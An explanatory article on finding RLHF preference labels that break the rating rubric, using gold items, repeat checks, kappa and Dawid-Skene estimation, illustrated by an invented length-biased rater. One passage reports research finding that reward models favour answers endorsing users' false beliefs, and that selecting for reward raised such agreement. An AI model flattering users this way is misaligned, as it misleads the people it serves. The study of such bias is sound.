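# Detecting human ratings that depart from the annotation rubric

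## What counts as a label that departs from the rubric?

Developers of large language models pay people to rate their models' answers. These raters usually follow a rubric, a set of written instructions that specifies what to judge, by which criteria and on which scale. Each recorded judgement is a label, and developers use the labels to train later models and compare finished ones. Some labels depart from the rubric, for instance because the rater clicked the wrong button, misunderstood a clause, or rewarded a quality that the rubric excludes, such as length. Developers look for these labels with planted test items, comparisons between raters, statistical models of rating behaviour and checks against the rubric's text. To use any of these methods, developers must first decide which labels count as departures, and that decision depends on what the labels are for.

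### How labels train a model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of training on such labels, into four steps. First, raters rank a model's answers by some criterion. Second, the developer combines the rankings where several people judged the same answers. Third, the developer uses the combined rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score. Fourth, the developer trains the language model further to make high-scoring answers more likely.

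NVIDIA's public dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the first two steps at large scale. The team took prompts from collections of chatbot conversations and generated two answers to each with two different models. Three to five raters compared each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better) and gave their reasons in a sentence or two. More than 6,400 people took part. For each pair, the team averaged the three ratings closest to one another, but dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart. The choice of one answer over the other is called a preference label.

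The reward model's training data contain the answers and the choices, usually without the rubric. Training adjusts the scores until they make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Equal scores give A an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead gives it about a 73% chance. The scores therefore reflect whatever raters consistently favour, whether or not the rubric mentions it.

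This is why the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain that deviations that are independent and centred on the intended preference average out as labels accumulate, but a tilt in one direction remains however many labels the developer collects. Suppose that a fifth of the labels come from raters whose chance of choosing a certain kind of answer is 15 percentage points too high. The pooled probability rises by 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03, say from 0.50 to 0.53, and the best-fitting score difference rises from 0 to ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Later training can magnify this difference. If the language model maximises reward under a penalty of strength λ for moving away from its starting point, the odds of the favoured answer grow by a factor of e^(0.12/λ), which is more than threefold when λ is 0.1.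 These values are illustrative, and the paper's hypothesis that distress among raters produces such a tilt has not yet been tested, but the arithmetic applies to a tilt from any cause.

Random slips also do some harm, because they reverse labels regardless of what the answers contain. This pulls every pooled probability toward one half and shrinks the score differences. Slips cannot reverse a difference unless they outnumber the correct labels.

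Tilted scores occur in practice. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied the tendency of models to agree with a user's false belief. For each prompt with such a belief, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers sampled several answers per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement with the false belief rose with the number of samples on the tilted prompts and fell on the others. They prove that a rater bias toward agreement would produce this tilt under idealised conditions, but they did not trace the tilt in their experiment to particular raters or labels.

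### The rater's own view, or a rule?

A label can break a rule only if the rater was given one to apply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) build their account on this point in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In descriptive annotation, raters give their own views, much as they would in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they are asked to set their own views aside and apply the one written in the project's guidelines.

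Under descriptive annotation, two raters who disagree may both be correct, and the disagreement alone does not show whether one of them clicked the wrong button. Under prescriptive annotation, a label that conflicts with the guidelines is an error, even if the rater sincerely holds the opposite view or most other raters chose the same label, because the standard is the written rule. When raters disagree under prescriptive annotation, either someone has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate.

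Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts with three groups of 20 raters. The opinion group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The guideline group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The definition group answered the same question as the guideline group but had only a short definition. Raw agreement was 73.9% in the opinion group, 93.7% in the guideline group and 72.5% in the definition group.

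Raw agreement flatters raters, since two people who answer at random also agree some of the time. Kappa is a measure that subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters choose between a left and a right answer, each picks each side half the time, and they agree on 82% of pairs. They would agree on 50% by chance, so kappa = (0.82 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend chance-corrected measures over raw percentages, with Cohen's kappa for two raters and Fleiss' kappa for larger groups in which everyone sees every item.

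The opinion group scored 0.20 on Fleiss' kappa, the guideline group 0.78 and the definition group 0.15. The opinion group's kappa is far below its 73.9% agreement because raters used one of the two labels much more often than the other, which makes chance agreement high. The definition group was asked a prescriptive question but agreed no better than people who gave their own opinions. A prescriptive project needs guidelines detailed enough to settle cases, not just a request for objective judgements. The size of the effect may differ on ordinary material, since the researchers used only posts on which an earlier panel of three had disagreed.

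High agreement also doesn't show that the rule is a good one. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that sorted television programmes by violence and focused so much on agreement that it put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The raters may have applied the scheme faithfully, in which case their labels would contain no departures but would still be of little use to anyone who wanted to know what viewers find violent.

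### Projects that mix the two

Few feedback projects fall entirely on one side of this division. Coyne's survey of the field divides raters' roles more finely, into three. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, supply evidence about facts or public opinion, or exercise their own authority as representatives of the public. Designers can overrule raters in the first role whenever they think a rater got it wrong, but overruling representatives would defeat the purpose of asking them. Raters who supply evidence about facts can be wrong even where no written rule exists, which is a reason to keep "error" and "departure from the rubric" separate.

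OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential RLHF project, combined a prescriptive approach with room for raters' judgment. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Coyne reports that they screened candidate raters partly by agreement with the researchers' labels. But the instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on the project, left some decisions to raters. Raters should look for helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and for most tasks truthfulness and harmlessness outrank helpfulness, unless one answer is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task does not seem to be high-stakes. Two careful raters can draw the line between "slightly" and "much" in different places without either breaking the rule. Coyne finds the reverse mixture at Anthropic, whose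 researchers in 2022 let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit but kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases with them. He argues that underspecified instructions yield a "fragmented hodgepodge", in which some labels reflect the designers' wishes, some an independent standard and some the rater's own preference.

Newer projects vary as much. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) comes close to pure prescription: raters received two numerical weights, 0.7071 for helpfulness and 0.7071 for appropriate length, and had to choose the answer that best matched them. Even with exact weights, raters had to use a good deal of judgement because they had no units for measuring either quality. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) openly mixes prescription with raters' own judgement.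 Its 16 raters went through calibration to give them a shared understanding of four dimensions of quality, but the project deliberately let them decide how to weight those dimensions.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) goes further and argues against treating disagreement in preference data as error, because differences between raters reflect the plurality of human values and a developer who discards them loses what the data were supposed to capture. The argument is strong for a question such as "which answer is more helpful overall?" but weak for one such as "does this answer contain incorrect information?" Wang and colleagues' guidelines contain both, the first as a summary rating and the second as a checkbox. So it is better to apply the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation to each question in a rubric than to a whole project. Coyne similarly recommends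 that designers split annotation into separate dimensions and decide the rater's role in each.

### Six causes of departure

For a prescriptive question, a label departs from the rubric if the rubric, correctly applied to that item, would not allow it. This depends only on the label, not on the rater's reasoning. If a rater reaches an allowed label through reasoning the rubric forbids, that label is not a departure, although the same reasoning will produce departures on other items.

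The causes still matter because they need different remedies and produce different patterns in the data. The examples below assume a rubric with two clauses: choose the answer with fewer factual errors, and ignore length.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | The rater judges correctly and records the wrong label | Finds fewer errors in the left answer, clicks the right one |
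| Misread clause | The rater applies a mistaken version of the rule | Counts spelling mistakes as factual errors |
| Substituted criterion | The rater judges by some other quality | Chooses the longer answer |
| Misuse of the scale | The rater gets the order right and the strength wrong | Marks a lead of one small error as "much better" |
| Low effort | The rater does not make the comparison | Clicks after reading two lines |
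| Deliberate falsification | The rater knowingly passes off a judgement nobody made | Invents a label and a reason for answers left unopened |

The distinction between a slip and a mistake, such as misreading a rubric clause, comes from psychology. A person can slip despite having correct and complete knowledge, whereas a mistake follows from wrong or incomplete knowledge (*Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, 2020). Retraining helps with a misread clause but does little for slips, which can still occur after many items as attention wanes. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) counts both as true errors, because the label was given for an invalid reason, and separates them from differing but equally valid labels.

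When raters substitute another criterion for the rubric's, the one most often suspected is length. In pairwise comparisons of clinical answers, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, even where the extra length brought no gain in safety. A finding about a whole dataset cannot identify which raters judged by length, and it can mislead because longer answers are often better. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), an extreme case, a rater who ignored the content and always picked the longer output would have chosen the better one in 99.3% of pairs. The human raters chose it in 66.9%. In a follow-up, 12 of the raters judged pairs again with the lengths reversed, for 300 judgements in all. Even this design does not isolate a preference for length, because rewriting a text to a target word count may also change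 its quality.

Raters can misuse the scale only when they record how strongly they prefer an answer. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates this misuse by moving labels one step up or down with equal probability, and describes it as the behaviour of raters who consistently apply the wrong thresholds. The simulation is milder than that description because its errors cancel on average, unlike those of a rater who always overstates. The NVIDIA data may contain a real instance. One contractor's ratings cluster around "better", at −2 and +2, while another's cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first contractor may have trained its raters to give firmer verdicts, but easier prompts in the second batch could also explain the difference.

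*Beyond Binary Preferences* represents low effort by replacing the true label with a random draw from the scale. Actual inattention may be less random, since a bored rater can fall into a systematic habit such as clicking the left answer every time. Deliberate falsification differs from low effort in that the rater intends to deceive. Its most obvious current form is handing the work to a chatbot. Wang and colleagues banned raters from copying AI-generated text and from using language models as tools, and both of their contractors took measures to enforce this.

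Cases where the rubric gives no answer belong in none of these classes. For example, each response may contain two factual errors of the same weight, with no clause to break the tie. Either choice is then compatible with the rubric, so neither is a departure. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), which draws on interviews with practitioners, also lists vague or incomplete guidelines as a source of problems separate from bias. Röttger and colleagues regard some gaps as inevitable. Telling a gap from a rater's error is a matter for adjudication, in which a qualified reviewer decides, with reasons, which label the rubric requires.

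### A running case: rater R4

An invented example lets us compare detection methods on equal terms. Under the rubric above, raters should choose the answer with fewer factual errors and ignore length. Every pair of answers has a correct choice. Compliant raters choose correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent of one another and of the answers' length. Two compliant raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of pairs. Their kappa is therefore 0.64, as computed earlier.

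Rater R4 always picks the longer answer. The longer answer is correct in 75% of pairs and appears equally often on the left and right. R4 therefore picks each side half the time, so a check for position bias would not flag R4.

Over 1,000 pairs, R4 produces 250 labels that depart from the rubric, and a compliant rater produces about 100. R4's other 750 labels match the rubric, even though R4 never applied it. All 250 of R4's departures favour the longer answer, whereas a compliant rater errs at the same 10% rate whether the longer answer is right or wrong.

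The Bradley-Terry formula gives the effect on a reward model. Suppose R4 supplies a tenth of the labels, compliant raters supply the rest, and the scores fit the pooled choices on each pair exactly. When the longer answer is wrong, its share of the choices rises from 10% to 19%, and its score rises by about 0.75 relative to the other answer's. When the longer answer is right, its share rises from 90% to 91%, and its relative score rises by about 0.12, so both changes favor longer answers. If a rater who guessed at random supplied that tenth instead, the correct answer's share would fall from 90% to 86% in both kinds of pair, and its lead in score would shrink by about 0.38. This would weaken the signal about factual errors without favoring longer answers.

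## How are raters tested with known answers and repeated items?

A developer who suspects that a rater is departing from the rubric can test that rater without waiting for other people to label the same answers. One way is to mix gold items, whose correct labels the developer settled beforehand, into the rater's ordinary work and check whether the rater labels them correctly. Another is to show the rater some items twice, which tests only whether the labels are consistent. Repeated items therefore can't catch rater R4, who always picks the longer answer, but gold items can when the shorter answer is correct.

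### How a gold check works

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say the developer should choose gold items that have a highly certain correct answer and look like the rest of the work. If people split evenly on a pair of answers, a rater's choice doesn't show whether they thought about it or clicked at random. If a gold item looks unusual, the rater may take unusual care over it. To find candidates in bulk, the researchers suggest using a reward model to estimate how likely people are to prefer each answer, and keeping the pairs on which it is most confident. They tried a public reward model on six preference datasets. On most of them, its prediction matched the human label for over 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth. Experts can then review the shortlist.

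Next, an adjudicator settles each item's correct label and writes down the rubric clause that decides it. If the rubric allows either label, the item can't serve as gold. Some projects rely on unanimity instead. *BenchPreS* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI assistants apply a user's stored preferences only where they fit, had three annotators label each item and kept only the items on which all three agreed. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that a unanimous label is wrong is 0.1³ / (0.9³ + 0.1³), or about 0.14%. But three people who misread a clause in the same way will also agree, so unanimity can't replace a written reason.

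The developer then hides the gold items among the ordinary ones. They should appear in the same interface, at unpredictable points, with the correct answer on the left as often as on the right. A rater's score is the number of gold items on which their label matches the settled one.

The last step is to set a threshold. A rater who scores at or below it gets a flag, which means that someone should review their work. The right threshold depends on how often good raters fail. If a compliant rater labels each gold item correctly with probability p, the chance of at most s correct labels out of n is

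P(score ≤ s) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from 0 to s

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Multiplying this chance by the number of compliant raters gives the expected number of false flags, and the developer can raise s until that number becomes too large to review.

Paying raters a bonus for passing reduces the benefit of adding gold items. If raters' effort were fixed, the chance of misjudging a good rater would fall exponentially with the number of items. But a rater who knows about the bonus has a reason to reduce their effort until they are just above the passing threshold, where raters are hard to classify. In the game-theoretic model that Liu, Cai and colleagues use, the variance of the result then falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items. Going from 40 gold items to 160 would cut the variance by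 a little more than half.

### What projects disclose about their checks

For InstructGPT, researchers screened candidate raters by comparing their labels with the researchers' own, an early check of this kind. The screening took place before hiring, so it did not measure how raters worked later.

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 have published details of their checks, which vary considerably. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark about social norms in physical situations, used a paid screening task to test whether candidates could follow the instructions, understand the terminology and pick the best actions. Only 33% of 350 candidates passed. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduces a preference dataset called Community Alignment, put attention tests into 9.4% of its training-phase tasks and removed anyone who failed two or more. During the main phase, raters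 had to give written reasons for 28% of their labels. The team audited these reasons and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones or seemed to have used AI to write them. Over the whole project, it removed more than 350 raters who had failed several checks.

Other teams exclude a rater after a single failure. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge answers about very long videos, asked people to compare pairs of answers. A tenth of the items were trivial questions, and the team discarded all ratings from any worker who got one wrong. *Beyond Labels* (2026), a study of how models can learn from people's rankings and selections, placed five sentences with an obvious sentiment at positions 1, 2, 11, 12 and 21, and excluded anyone who missed one.

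Excluding raters after a single failure is fair only if the items are very easy. If compliant raters get each gold item right 90% of the time, this rule would exclude 41% of them over five items (1 − 0.9⁵). At 99% per item, it would exclude about 5%. The rule therefore needs questions that nearly everyone answers correctly, which mainly measure whether raters are paying attention. An attentive rater who applies the wrong criterion will usually pass. These example projects may not be typical. Most collected human labels to validate a benchmark or study a learning method, so Community Alignment is the closest to the feedback data developers use for training.

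### R4 on 40 gold items

Suppose the developer gives 40 gold items to R4, and the longer answer is correct in three-quarters of them, as in the data as a whole. R4 gets 30 right. A compliant rater averages 36 and has a probability of about 0.005 of scoring 30 or lower. But if the developer flags everyone who scores 30 or lower, one or two out of 300 compliant raters would be flagged by chance, and the total score alone can't distinguish them from R4.

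The total also depends on which items are drawn. If the developer picks the 40 items at random instead of fixing the proportion, R4 scores above 30 about 44% of the time and isn't flagged. A score of 30 can also have different causes. A rater who works carefully on five items in eight and guesses on the rest would also average 30 of 40, because 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.5 = 0.75.

Splitting the score removes the ambiguity. On the 10 gold items where the shorter answer is correct, R4 scores 0. A compliant rater averages 9 on these items and would score 0 about once in ten billion times. The half-careful rater averages 7.5 and would score 0 about once in a million times. Even a rater who guessed on every item would score 0 only once in 1,024 times. A score this far below chance means something is leading the rater to choose the answers marked wrong, although the developer must still rule out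 errors in the gold answers.

The developer should build the gold set around the rubric's clauses, with a group of items for each mistake that matters. To test "ignore length", the developer should include some pairs in which the shorter answer has fewer factual errors and some in which the longer one does. Otherwise, a rater who always chose the shorter answer would pass. To test whether raters count spelling mistakes as factual errors, the developer should put more spelling mistakes in the answer with fewer factual errors. Ten items per group can be enough. If the developer flags anyone with five or fewer correct, a compliant rater fails a group with a probability of about 0.0016. Testing 300 compliant raters on five groups would then produce two or three false flags, while R4 would fail the length group every time.

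A random sample of ordinary work may contain hardly any of these revealing items. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, an extreme case, the longer output was better in 99.3% of pairs, so about three-quarters of random 40-item samples would contain no pair in which the shorter output was better. R4 would get a perfect score on all of those samples.

### Wrong answers, recognisable items and easy items

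Wrong gold answers make a gold check much less reliable. If 4 of the 40 answers are the reverse of what the rubric requires, a compliant rater's average score falls from 36 to 32.8, and the chance of scoring 30 or lower rises from 0.5% to about 11%. Among 300 compliant raters, false flags rise from one or two to about 34. If all four mistakes favour the longer answer, R4 scores 34, more than the average compliant rater.

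Some gold answers may be wrong. In *PlaylistEval*, most raters rejected the benchmark's intended answer in 5 of 152 pairs, or about 3%, although the raters may have been the ones at fault. Scoring the items as well as the raters helps find these errors. A compliant rater misses an item 10% of the time when its gold answer is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong. If the gold answer is right, the chance that six or more of ten compliant raters miss the item is about 1 in 7,000. An item missed that often should go back to the adjudicator, who should decide it from the rubric and not from the vote, because a widespread misreading produces the same pattern.

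Raters can also learn to recognise gold items. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared two kinds of gold item with 90 raters on the recruitment platform Prolific. Some were ordinary-looking pairs selected by the researchers' reward-model method. Others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option", a common device in surveys. For each kind, the researchers compared accuracy on the remaining work between raters who got every gold item right and raters who missed at least one. The gap was larger for the ordinary-looking items, probably because anyone who notices an instruction can obey it and return to their usual habits on the next item.

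Raters can still identify gold items that look ordinary. If a normal pair goes to three or five raters but a gold pair goes to all 300, raters who compare the pairs they received will soon find the gold ones. Fixed positions, like those in *Beyond Labels*, also make gold items easier to find. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using a few tens of gold items, up to about a hundred. They caution against relying on very few, citing an attack that Checco, Bates and Demartini described in 2018. A developer can also draw each rater's gold items from a larger pool, vary their positions and retire items that have been used for a long time.

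Choosing only items with certain answers tends to make a gold set easy. *BenchPreS* dropped cases on which its annotators disagreed, such as whether an unusual formatting style suits a formal message. That made sense for a benchmark, but a gold set without disputed cases can't show how raters handle the disputed clause. Similarly, if items are selected with a reward model that has learned to favour length, its most confident pairs may be mostly those in which the longer answer wins, and R4 would pass easily.

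A useful test item has a known answer that is certain but not obvious. For example, an item might pair a short, plain response that has no mistakes with a long, polished one that has two false dates. The rubric clearly favors the short one, but a rater swayed by length or polish will choose the long one. An adjudicator can find or write such pairs, whereas filtering for agreement or for a model's confidence tends to remove them.

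### Asking the same rater twice

Gold items need a correct answer, which many preference tasks don't have. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose repeat items for these tasks. In their model, a rater judges each item carefully with probability η and otherwise flips a coin. Careful raters can still prefer different answers. The developer wants to know whether η is high enough, for example at least 95% rather than 80% or less.

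One option is for an expert to label a sample of the rater's items. Let p be the probability that a careful rater picks the first answer in a pair and q the probability that the expert does. The rater and the expert then agree with probability

(1 + c × η) / 2, where c is the average of 4 × (p − ½) × (q − ½)

The other option is self-consistency monitoring, in which the rater labels some items a second time. Even a careful rater may change their mind, and the model allows for this with a number δ, where δ/2 is the chance that a careful rater's two labels differ. The two labels agree with probability

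(1 + (1 − δ) × η) / 2

The factor in front of η determines how informative each checked item is. Suppose 70% of careful raters and 70% of experts would choose the same answer in each pair. Then c is only 0.16. A fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of items agrees 56.4% of the time. Telling them apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction would take roughly 10,000 expert labels. If δ is 0.02, the same two raters repeat their own answers 99% and 89% of the time, respectively, and about 60 repeated items are enough to tell them apart.

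Liu, Wang and colleagues took preference probabilities for four public datasets, either from the data or from models trained on them. They then calculated the smallest error that any expert-based test could achieve, defined as the chance of passing a careless rater plus the chance of failing a careful one. On PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra, it took between 100 and 500 checked labels per rater to reduce this error to a reasonable level. Far fewer were enough on Skywork, because one answer was usually clearly better. If raters produce 1,000 labels a week and the developer tests them weekly, experts would have to check a few hundred labels from every rater each week. The researchers point out that a developer with that budget could hire the experts to do the labelling instead.

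In this comparison, self-consistency monitoring had a smaller error over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU, where many pairs had preference probabilities near 50%. These results were calculated from the preference probabilities and assumed values of δ, so their accuracy depends on how stable careful raters really are.

Repeats can lose their advantage when a rubric has correct answers. In the R4 example, a careful rater is right 90% of the time and the adjudicated answer is certain to be correct, so c is 4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the rater's errors are independent between the two occasions, the same rater repeats a label only 82% of the time, so 1 − δ is 0.64. Each gold item is therefore more informative than each repeat. With 20 gold items, flagging anyone with 13 or fewer correct would catch 94% of raters who guess on everything and flag 0.2% of compliant raters. With 20 repeats,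 flagging anyone with 11 or fewer matching pairs would catch 75% of the guessers and flag 0.5% of compliant raters.

Repeats are cheaper, though, because nobody has to establish the correct answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5 to 8% of each rater's items, with a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per rater. They recommend placing at least 20 other items between repeats so that the rater doesn't remember the first label. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also suggest reversing the order of the two answers when some pairs are repeated, because a rater who always clicks on the left would otherwise appear perfectly consistent.

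### Inconsistency in two public datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues also checked existing data for inconsistency, looking for cases where one person had rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. They used PRISM, in which people rated models' replies on a 100-point scale, and *PluriHarms* (2026), in which people in the United States rated how harmful English-language prompts were, also out of 100.

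PRISM's main table lists 136 such differences among 683 pairs, or 20%. A robustness check at the same similarity threshold lists 24,138 among 43,933, or 55%, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. Not all the differences were inconsistencies, because only 65 of the 136 cases involved identical prompts and replies, and people may reasonably give different scores to different replies. The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which the prompt, reply and model were the same. One person gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases concerned content on which nobody could plausibly have a stable preference. They selected these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the cases can't show how often people contradict themselves on identical items.

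PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the researchers compared prompts with similar meanings. On three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

PluriHarms reports that removing the most inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. The researchers judged consistency from each rater's scores on prompts with the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than from repeated items. They measured how much a rater's scores varied within a theme and divided this by the variation expected in random groups of the same rater's scores. A ratio well below 1 counted as consistent, and a ratio near or above 1 as inconsistent.

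The variation in a rater's scores within a theme is a weak measure of carelessness. Two prompts about privacy can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful rater should score them differently. A rater who gives every prompt on a theme the same score would look more consistent than one who reads each prompt closely. Dividing by the rater's overall variation corrects for how widely they use the scale, but not for real differences between prompts.

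The 13 points are the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who gave higher harm scores, and the less consistent half. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by half as much, or about 6.6 points. For the flipped labels, the appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half did so on 11. The appendix doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6%.

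The results do support the narrower conclusion that filtering on this measure changes the content of the data as well as the amount of noise. The raters it removes are more lenient on average, so the remaining labels are stricter. Stricter labels may not be better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say they don't know whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

### Predicting a rater's labels from their other labels

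Most datasets contain few repeated items, and comparing similar items by hand is slow. In *ARTICLE* (AAAI 2025), Dutta, Pandita and colleagues use a language model instead. They show the model ten of a rater's labels as examples and ask it to predict the rest. If the predictions are poor, they conclude that the rater is inconsistent and remove all of that rater's labels. They score the predictions with F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the comments the rater called offensive and rarely applies that label to others.

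Raters with unusual opinions can pass this method because it checks only whether their labels are consistent with each other. Methods that rely on agreement with other raters may penalise someone for belonging to a minority. The researchers tested the consistency method on two collections of online comments that people had rated for offensiveness. With a threshold of 0.45, they kept about 70% of the raters in one collection and 55% in the other.

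They then asked a language model to predict the combined labels of Democrats, Republicans and independents. Predictions were generally better after the filtering, and better than after filtering with CrowdTruth, a method based on agreement between raters. For Democrats, the F1 scores were 0.696 against 0.669 in the larger collection and 0.616 against 0.449 in the smaller one. The comparison is partly circular because the researchers used the same model to select the raters and to predict the labels, so they had already removed the raters it predicted poorly. Better predictions therefore don't prove that the remaining labels are more accurate.

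The choice of language model did not much affect which raters were labeled inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the selection with other models, the sets of inconsistent raters overlapped by 60 to 68%, measured as the share of raters in either set who were in both. The overlap with CrowdTruth's set was only 16 to 40%, so the two approaches identify mostly different people. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't reliably distinguish justified disagreement from real inconsistency and that it works less well for raters with few labels. They tested it only on offensive speech, and a rater's choice between two long answers to a prompt may be harder to predict from ten examples.

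### Consistent use of the wrong criterion

These consistency checks all miss R4, who always picks the longer answer and so gives the same label each time an item is repeated. A compliant rater's labels match only 82% of the time. If the developer gave every rater 20 repeated items and flagged anyone with fewer than 16 matches, the check would flag about 28% of compliant raters and never R4. A language model that worked out R4's habit from ten examples could predict R4's other labels almost perfectly, but it could predict a compliant rater's labels with only about 90% accuracy because compliant raters make occasional random errors.

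The expected results for five kinds of rater make the difference visible:

| Rater | Correct out of 40 gold items | Correct out of the 10 where the shorter answer is right | Same choice on repeats | Same choice with sides swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 36 | 9 | 82% | 82% |
| R4 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Careful on five items in eight, guesses on the rest | 30 | 7.5 | 70% | 70% |
| Guesses on everything | 20 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
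| Always clicks left | 20 | 5 | 100% | 0% |

Repeating items identifies raters who guess, and swapping the sides identifies raters who always click left. Both kinds of rater are careless, and their labels change when they should not. R4 isn't careless in this sense. Ghafouri and colleagues likewise point out that if a rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", the labels will be stable but will measure something other than what the developer intended.

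A compliant rater could be as consistent as R4, who matched on all 20 repeats. The chance is only about 2% for any one compliant rater, but among 300 of them about six would do so by luck, and an expert who never made a mistake would do so every time. The ten gold items where the shorter answer is correct would distinguish that expert from R4, because the expert would get all of them right and R4 would get none.

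## What does comparing raters with one another reveal?

When several people label the same pairs, a developer can compare them without first deciding the correct labels. A rater who departs from the rubric more often than the others should also disagree with them more often. Rater R4 always picks the longer answer and so passes every repeat test, but stands out in this comparison as long as most of the other raters follow the rubric.

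### Average agreement with peers

The simplest score for a rater is their average kappa, or chance-corrected agreement, with every other rater. R4 agrees with a compliant rater on 90% of the pairs in which the longer answer is right and on 10% of the rest. Their overall agreement is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, which gives a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.64 between two compliant raters. In a pool of five compliant raters and R4, R4 averages 0.40 and each of the others averages 0.59.

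The gap is visible only if the raters have enough pairs in common. If R4 and a peer share 50 pairs, the 95% range around R4's kappa runs from about 0.15 to 0.65, which includes the value for a compliant rater. With 400 shared pairs, the range narrows to between 0.31 and 0.49. Passonneau and Carpenter complain in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that people rarely report such ranges for agreement statistics.

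Average agreement also doesn't tell the developer when to stop removing raters. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, point out that dropping the rater who agrees least always raises the agreement among those who remain, whatever the quality of the dropped labels. A developer who kept removing raters to raise agreement would end up with only one. If raters give scores instead of choosing between answers, agreement also falls for a rater who is merely severe, meaning that they consistently give lower scores than others.

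### Estimating error rates and true labels together

An average also doesn't show what kind of mistakes a rater makes. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this for patient records, where several doctors may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their model gives each rater a table of error rates that lists, for each possible true label, how often the rater gives each available label.

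If the developer knew the true labels, filling in the tables would be a matter of counting. If the developer knew the tables, working out the probable true labels would be a matter of multiplying. Since neither is known, the method starts from a guess, usually the share of votes for each label, and alternates between the two calculations:

1. Update the tables. The chance that a rater gives label k when the truth is t = (sum of the probabilities of t over the pairs the rater labelled k) / (sum of the probabilities of t over all the rater's pairs). The overall share of t is its average probability across all pairs.
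2. Update the true labels. The probability that the truth for a pair is t is proportional to (overall share of t) × (the chance, from each rater's table, of the label that rater gave if the truth were t), multiplied over all the pair's raters.

For example, two raters who follow the rubric, A and B, and a third rater, R4, label ten pairs of answers in one round. The developer records whether each rater chose the longer or the shorter answer in each pair.

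| Votes | Pairs | Probability that the longer answer is right, from vote shares | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three choose longer | 6 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| A and B choose shorter, R4 longer | 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| A and B split, R4 chooses longer | 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The vote shares add up to 8 pairs in which the longer answer is right and 2 in which the shorter one is. A chose the longer answer in 6.67 of those 8 and the shorter answer in 1.67 of those 2, so A was correct 83% of the time in both rows of A's table. B's table is the same. R4 chose the longer answer 100% of the time in both rows.

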